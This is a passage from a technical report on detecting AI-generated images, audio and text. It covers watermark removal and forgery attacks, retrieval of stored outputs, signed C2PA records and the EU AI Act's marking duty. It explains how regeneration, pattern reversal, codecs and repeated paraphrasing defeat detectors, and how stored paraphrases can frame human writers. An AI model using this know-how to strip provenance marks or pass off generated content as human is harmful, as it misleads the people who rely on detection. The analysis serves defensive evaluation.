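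Nobody knows how to build such a rule for real images. A diffusion model fills in detail from its own distribution, which differs from those of cameras and other software. The theorem also applies only to watermarks that don't affect what the picture shows.

### Marks in what the picture shows

Zhao and colleagues made an exception for semantic watermarks, which may change the picture as long as it stays similar and suitable for its purpose. Their example is Tree-Ring, which plants a ring pattern in the frequencies of the starting noise, so the generator produces a somewhat different picture. This mark was more resilient to regeneration than marks added after generation. Zhao and colleagues call such marks somewhat "visible" because a viewer could see a difference by comparing the marked picture with the unmarked one.

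Regeneration can erase a watermark even when the watermark is computed from the image's content. *MetaSeal* (2025) computes a cryptographic signature from the content to prevent forgery, then hides the signature in the image as a scannable pattern. Regeneration made the pattern unreadable. In the reported case, it also damaged the image considerably, lowering the PSNR relative to the unmarked image from 35.6 to 23.2 decibels, a 17-fold increase in squared error.

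If a pattern stays the same in every image, an attacker can learn it from examples. Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, tested an attack that pushes the latent towards the opposite of the planted pattern. The AUROC of four schemes, including Gaussian Shading and RingID, fell below 0.1. As with the paraphrased texts that fooled DetectGPT, reversing the scores would help, here raising the AUROC above 0.9. By Sadasivan and colleagues' ceiling on AUROC, the total variation distance between attacked and unmarked images was therefore still above 0.55.

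Zhu and colleagues therefore flag an image if its latent lies unusually close to the pattern or to its opposite. They also vary the pattern's position and the step at which it is added according to the image's subject. The provider first generates an unmarked image, sorts it into a cluster of similar subjects and looks up the settings for that cluster. The detector sorts the suspect image in the same way to find its settings. The scheme held up much better than the earlier ones against three removal attacks and three forgery attacks. But the clustering adds a weakness, because an edit large enough to move the image into another cluster would make the detector use the wrong settings.

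A mark in visible content, like a mark in the meaning of a text, needs enough free choices to hold it, and a regenerated picture has to preserve those choices. An invented landscape has many, such as where the trees stand or what shape the coastline takes. A chart whose values must be right has far fewer, as does an edited news photograph. Gao and colleagues note that a mark in graphics drawn by a program can reach the viewer if it alters visible geometry or texture, even though rendering erases differences that never show in the pixels.

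### Recompression, and what changes for sound

Platforms recompress most pictures before people see them. JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks and stores fine detail more coarsely than broad shapes. Because a platform processes real and generated images the same way, recompression cannot improve the best possible detector that works without a watermark. How much accuracy that detector loses depends on how much of its evidence is in the fine detail.

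Goonatilake and Ateniese's classifiers use no planted signal, so they show the effect, although they look for traces of removal tools rather than traces of AI generation. The researchers compressed clean images and UnMarker's output in the same way and measured the share of UnMarker images the classifiers caught.

| JPEG quality | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
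| 90 | 96.6% | 91.9% |
| 85 | 93.3% | 27.8% |
| 75 | 74.5% | about 28% |

At quality 85 the AUROC was still 0.994, but at the stricter threshold the classifier missed almost three quarters of the images. A platform that checks millions of pictures a day needs that threshold. Cropping, rotation, scaling and colour changes did not reduce detection, but smoothing with a bilateral filter, which blurs texture and keeps edges, lowered it to 15% at 0.1% false positives. The classifier was trained on a mixture of ten such edits. Training it on one platform's compression settings might recover some of the loss.

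The regeneration theorem applies to sound as well as pictures, because a sound recording is also a list of numbers. The distance Δ grows with the square root of the recording's length. Ten seconds of sound at 44,100 samples per second has 441,000 numbers, so a mark with a typical size of 0.1% of full volume has a Δ of about 0.66. Reaching r = 1 by adding noise to the waveform therefore takes noise at about two thirds of full volume. Video follows the same rule, so if every frame carries an equally strong mark, ten seconds at 24 frames per second needs about 15 times as much noise as one frame to reach the same r.

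Audio codecs, the programs that compress sound, can remove a mark without adding noise. A codec saves space by discarding components that louder sounds mask, and a mark found only in those components disappears with them. The compressed file is rarely too small to carry a detectable mark. A learned codec, which rebuilds sound from a short sequence of codes, might use 6,000 bits per second, or 60,000 bits for ten seconds, thousands of times the 20 that detection needs. But the mark can be detected only if it affects the codes, and it is unlikely to affect them much if the codec was trained to ignore inaudible differences.

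Learned codecs can also lead detectors that don't rely on watermarks to mistake human speech for synthetic speech. The codec rebuilds both kinds of speech with the same network, which can leave traces in both. A detector that has learned to associate these traces with synthetic speech may flag a genuine phone call. Its false-positive rate on human speech that has passed through the codec therefore matters as much as the share of synthetic speech it catches.

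### Tests at equal visual quality

Current comparisons confound the strength of a watermark with the strength of the attack. The regeneration that failed to remove the latent mark barely changed the picture, while the one that defeated MetaSeal damaged it heavily. A fair test would increase the noise for each scheme until a fixed share of viewers, say 60%, preferred the marked picture to the rebuilt one, then report how many marks remained. It would use the same prompts and rebuilding model for marks added after generation, marks in the latent and marks in visible content. For marks added after generation, researchers should also measure LΔ/σ to show whether a detector failed because of the theorem's limit or because of its design.

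Detectors should have the same chance to adapt as attackers, by searching over crops and scales, testing for reversed patterns and retraining on compressed material. Each test needs two false-positive rates, one for untouched human content and one for human content that has passed through the same codec, platform or generator. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points takes about 25,000 human images or recordings.

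For marks tied to content, viewers should also judge whether the marked picture still does what the user asked, because the provider could otherwise gain robustness by departing from the prompt. The most informative tests use prompts that leave little freedom, such as a request for a labelled diagram or for a given sentence in a given voice. If a mark survives heavy regeneration in these tests without altering anything the user specified, some detail beyond the content must be surviving too, and the assumption that only content survives would be wrong for that model.

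## Do stored records and signatures escape the limits?

The limits so far apply to a detector that has only the content and perhaps a secret key. A provider can also keep a copy of everything its model writes, or attach a signed statement of origin to each file. A rewriter cannot change the provider's copy, but can still change the text that the detector compares with it.

### Searching the provider's own output

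Krishna and colleagues tried two ways of comparing a submitted text with stored outputs. The first turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how similar the lists are. The second uses BM25, a standard search-engine method, to find the stored text that shares the most distinctive words with the submitted one, then scores their word overlap. In both cases, the detector flags the text if the best score in the database exceeds a threshold.

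A record helps even if the model writes exactly as people do. Suppose people and the model both choose uniformly at random among 10⁸⁷ possible texts. The total variation distance is then zero, and a detector without a record can only guess. But a provider that has stored a billion outputs can check whether the text is one of them, and the probability that a person's text matches one by chance is one in 10⁷⁸.

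Rewording removes much of this advantage, because the provider can then match only on what the rewriter kept. If only the meaning survives, its entropy limits the search as it limits a watermark. A human text may also match a stored one by coincidence, since two writers can make the same points independently.

### How false matches grow

Let q be the chance that one stored text, written independently of a given human text, is close enough to match it. If the database holds N independent texts, none of them matches with probability (1 − q)^N, so the false-positive rate is

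FPR = 1 − (1 − q)^N

which is about Nq while Nq is small. Suppose the content that survives rewording amounts to k balanced yes-or-no choices, including the choice of topic, and the detector flags a text only if all of them agree. Then q = 2^(−k). The table uses the estimate by Krishna and colleagues of 5 million queries a day for a popular service.

| Stored texts | FPR if 30 choices survive | FPR if 40 choices survive |
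|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 1.4% | 0.001% |
| 70 million (two weeks) | 6.3% | 0.006% |
| 1,825 million (one year) | 82% | 0.17% |

Each time the database doubles, one more choice must survive the transformation to keep the same false-positive rate. Keeping that rate at 1% requires 31 surviving choices with 15 million texts and 38 with a year's worth. For the same reason, the number of surviving choices needed to identify a user grows with the logarithm of the number of users.

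Real databases are less even than this, because many people ask about the same things. Suppose the answers to an exam question differ only in ten independent choices, each between two equally likely options. If the database holds 1,000 answers to that question, a student who never used the model has a 62% chance of matching one of them. Krishna and colleagues suggest that teachers search only the texts generated while an assignment was open. This would exclude most unrelated texts but keep the answers that classmates requested, which are the most likely to match falsely.

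Krishna and colleagues expect such coincidences to become rare in long texts. They add that BM25 also counts shared words, and independent authors are less likely to share words than ideas. But the more a match depends on words, the more a rewriter can weaken it.

As with any detector, false alarms can still outnumber correct matches when few of the texts checked are machine-generated.

### Tests of search

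In their largest test, Krishna and colleagues stored 15 million texts from each of two sources, a model trained on books and the same model trained on Wikipedia. They used DIPPER to paraphrase 2,000 of the texts once, and reset the threshold for each database size to keep the false-positive rate at 1%. As the database grew from 1 million texts to 15 million, the share of paraphrases caught fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for Wikipedia.

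If each further 15-fold increase lowered these figures by the same number of percentage points, they would fall to about 96% and 63% for a year's worth of outputs. This is a crude extrapolation from a short range. Krishna and colleagues note that a test with a billion texts probably needs a provider's own database, since buying that many outputs would have cost about $1 million.

Search still did far better than a watermark in a smaller test with 9,000 stored answers from three models. BM25 caught 95.2% of the most heavily reworded answers from GPT2-XL, search by meaning caught 75.4%, and the green-list watermark caught 55.8%. With 2 million stored texts, BM25 caught fewer than a quarter of 20-token paraphrases, and its performance improved with length before levelling off at about 50 tokens.

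Repeated paraphrasing weakened retrieval more than a single round did. Sadasivan and colleagues stored 1,000 outputs from a small model and reworded them with the paraphrasing model DIPPER. A search of the stored outputs matched almost all of the reworded texts after one round but fewer than about 60% after five. The database was too small for its size to explain the drop.

Ghosal and colleagues ask whether such a failure means that the paraphrases had lost the original meaning or that the search failed to recognise it. Ratings by Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that both happened. Raters judged that 17.5% of DIPPER's fifth-round paraphrases kept the topic but little of the information, compared with none after the first round. The search missed more than twice that share, so it probably also missed texts that kept most of the original meaning. The ratings came from a separate sample of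 20 passages, so they can't give the exact proportions.

Sadasivan and colleagues also made the search flag human writing by asking the model to paraphrase it. The provider stored the paraphrase, and the search then flagged the human original every time. A teacher could frame a student this way, and a student who asked a chatbot to reword an essay might incriminate themselves by accident. A provider that stored prompts and dates could see that the essay came first, but it would have to keep even more of its users' writing.

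Famous texts cause a similar problem. If a model recites the Gettysburg Address, the speech enters the database, and later copies of it look machine-generated. Krishna and colleagues propose also searching the model's training data, which would contain such texts.

### The privacy cost

The main obstacle to searching stored chatbot output is that the search service reveals something about everyone's conversations. Someone who suspects that a colleague used a chatbot to draft a complaint could submit a guess at its contents, and a match would support the suspicion. Storage is a smaller problem, since Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a month of ChatGPT's output would take up about 5 terabytes, which would fit on a portable hard disk.

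Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting the service to trusted users, returning only a yes or no, restricting the number of queries and removing private details from the database. Removing those details may make matching harder, because some of them help distinguish one text from another. Providers also cannot search each other's databases, and people who run an open model on their own computers leave no record.

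Watermarks can raise a similar concern. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that a provider could give each customer a different key, then trace a text to a customer by checking which key matches. Anthropic states that its mark carries no identifying information. Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside experiment can confirm or refute this, and that doing so would require an audit of how the company assigns its keys.

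### Signed origin records

A provider can also send the record with the file. It writes a short statement of origin, computes a hash of the content and signs both with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the provider signed the statement and that the content has not changed since. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

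A signature does not require any freedom to vary the content, so even an all-black image can carry one. False positives are practically impossible, because an outsider would have to forge the signature. But a valid signature shows only who vouched for the file, and whether the signed statement is true depends on the signer.

The evidence is also stored alongside the content, so it is lost when someone takes a screenshot or copies text into another program. The detector then has only the content, and the earlier limits apply in full. A missing signature is not evidence of human origin, because the file may come from a model or camera that doesn't sign its output.

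### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty does not cover assistance with standard editing or certain systems that the law authorises for dealing with crime.

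The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and according to the law firm Steptoe, systems on the market before August had until 2 December to comply. That date has passed, so the duty covers both old and new systems.

On 10 June, the European Commission published the final version of a voluntary code of practice that sets out specific measures for meeting the duty. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that providers can use the code to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Providers that don't sign must show national authorities that their own measures are adequate. Signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance, according to Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) in *Watermarking*.

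The Code combines several kinds of evidence because each can fail. Signatories add signed, time-stamped metadata, and IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, concludes that only C2PA currently fits that description. Signatories also add an imperceptible watermark, which may remain after the metadata is removed. Logging outputs, or fingerprints computed from them, is optional. When their systems transform a file, signatories must preserve existing metadata as far as feasible, and their terms must forbid users from removing it.

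Plain text is an exception because it can't reliably keep metadata, so one layer is enough. The Code requires a watermark on texts longer than 200 tokens.

The human-rights organisation WITNESS, in its *Submission COP Second draft* (2026), objected that the draft Code acknowledged privacy concerns for watermarks and logging but not for signed metadata, the most widely applicable measure. The final Code encourages signatories to leave private information out of any additional metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it.

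### Which demands the theorems leave achievable

No theorem prevents signing files or verifying intact ones. A watermark can also be detected in 200 tokens of unedited prose if the model had enough freedom in choosing tokens. Watermarks are harder to detect in code. When Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models, detection of watermarked code stayed close to chance.

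The Code also calls for tests against ordinary changes such as synonyms, paraphrasing and translation. A watermark whose signal depends on the four preceding tokens fades quickly when tokens are randomly replaced, so the Code's minimum length soon becomes too short. By the formula of Delbianco and colleagues, a 200-token text carries as much evidence as about 70 untouched tokens when 10% of its tokens are replaced, and about 21 when 20% are replaced.

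In their simulation, a rule that counted only the surviving signals and ignored how damaged ones dilute them overstated the tolerable replacement rate almost twofold. They conclude that the length at which providers must add a watermark differs from the length at which the result can support a firm verdict.

Zhang and colleagues' theorem rules out a general guarantee against every capable attacker. The Code calls for signatories to test against deliberate attacks, not to defeat all of them, and the Act requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible. So neither requires such a guarantee, though a regulator still has to decide how much robustness is feasible.

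A detector can be reliable in the sense of having known error rates for specified kinds of text. Delbianco and colleagues propose comparing each text's score with those of two reference collections, one watermarked and one unmarked. The detector reports support for a watermark if the score would be unusual for unmarked text but not for marked text, and no support in the opposite case. If the score fits both collections or neither, the result is inconclusive. The provider sets separate limits on how often the detector wrongly attributes a text and how often it wrongly clears one. These limits hold only if new texts resemble the reference collections, so error rates may exceed them when text has been rewritten by an unfamiliar paraphraser.

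The Code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, but checking a text with many detectors raises the chance of a false positive. If a checker ran 20 independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, at least one would flag a human-written text 18% of the time. IPTC describes two remedies in the Code, a shared standard that directs a query to the right detector and a readable "signpost" in the content that names that detector. Transforming the content may also remove the signpost.

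The Code lets providers restrict access to text detectors while results remain unreliable, provided that verified experts can still use them. This makes it harder for attackers to adjust a text until it evades detection, but also harder for outsiders to check a provider's claims. Nemecek and colleagues consider the difficulty of outside checking the main failure of the present system. They call for matched outputs with and without the watermark, disclosure of its settings, accredited audits and a shared test protocol.

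### Measuring how much records help

A provider could settle much of the dispute about search by testing it on billions of its own stored outputs. The test's human texts should answer the same questions as the stored outputs, because texts on unrelated topics would make false matches look rarer than they are. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.01% with a standard error of 0.002 percentage points takes about 250,000 human texts.

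Human readers should also judge whether the paraphrases that the search misses after each round still make the same points as the original. If most do, the search method is causing the misses and the provider can improve it, but if most have lost the original content, a better method could recover little.

The share of signed files that still carry a valid signature when they reach a reader is unknown. Researchers could post signed images, recordings and videos on the main platforms, then download, screenshot and repost them, and count the surviving signatures at each step. Repeating the test with the watermark and the provider's log would show how often each identifies a file that has lost its signature.
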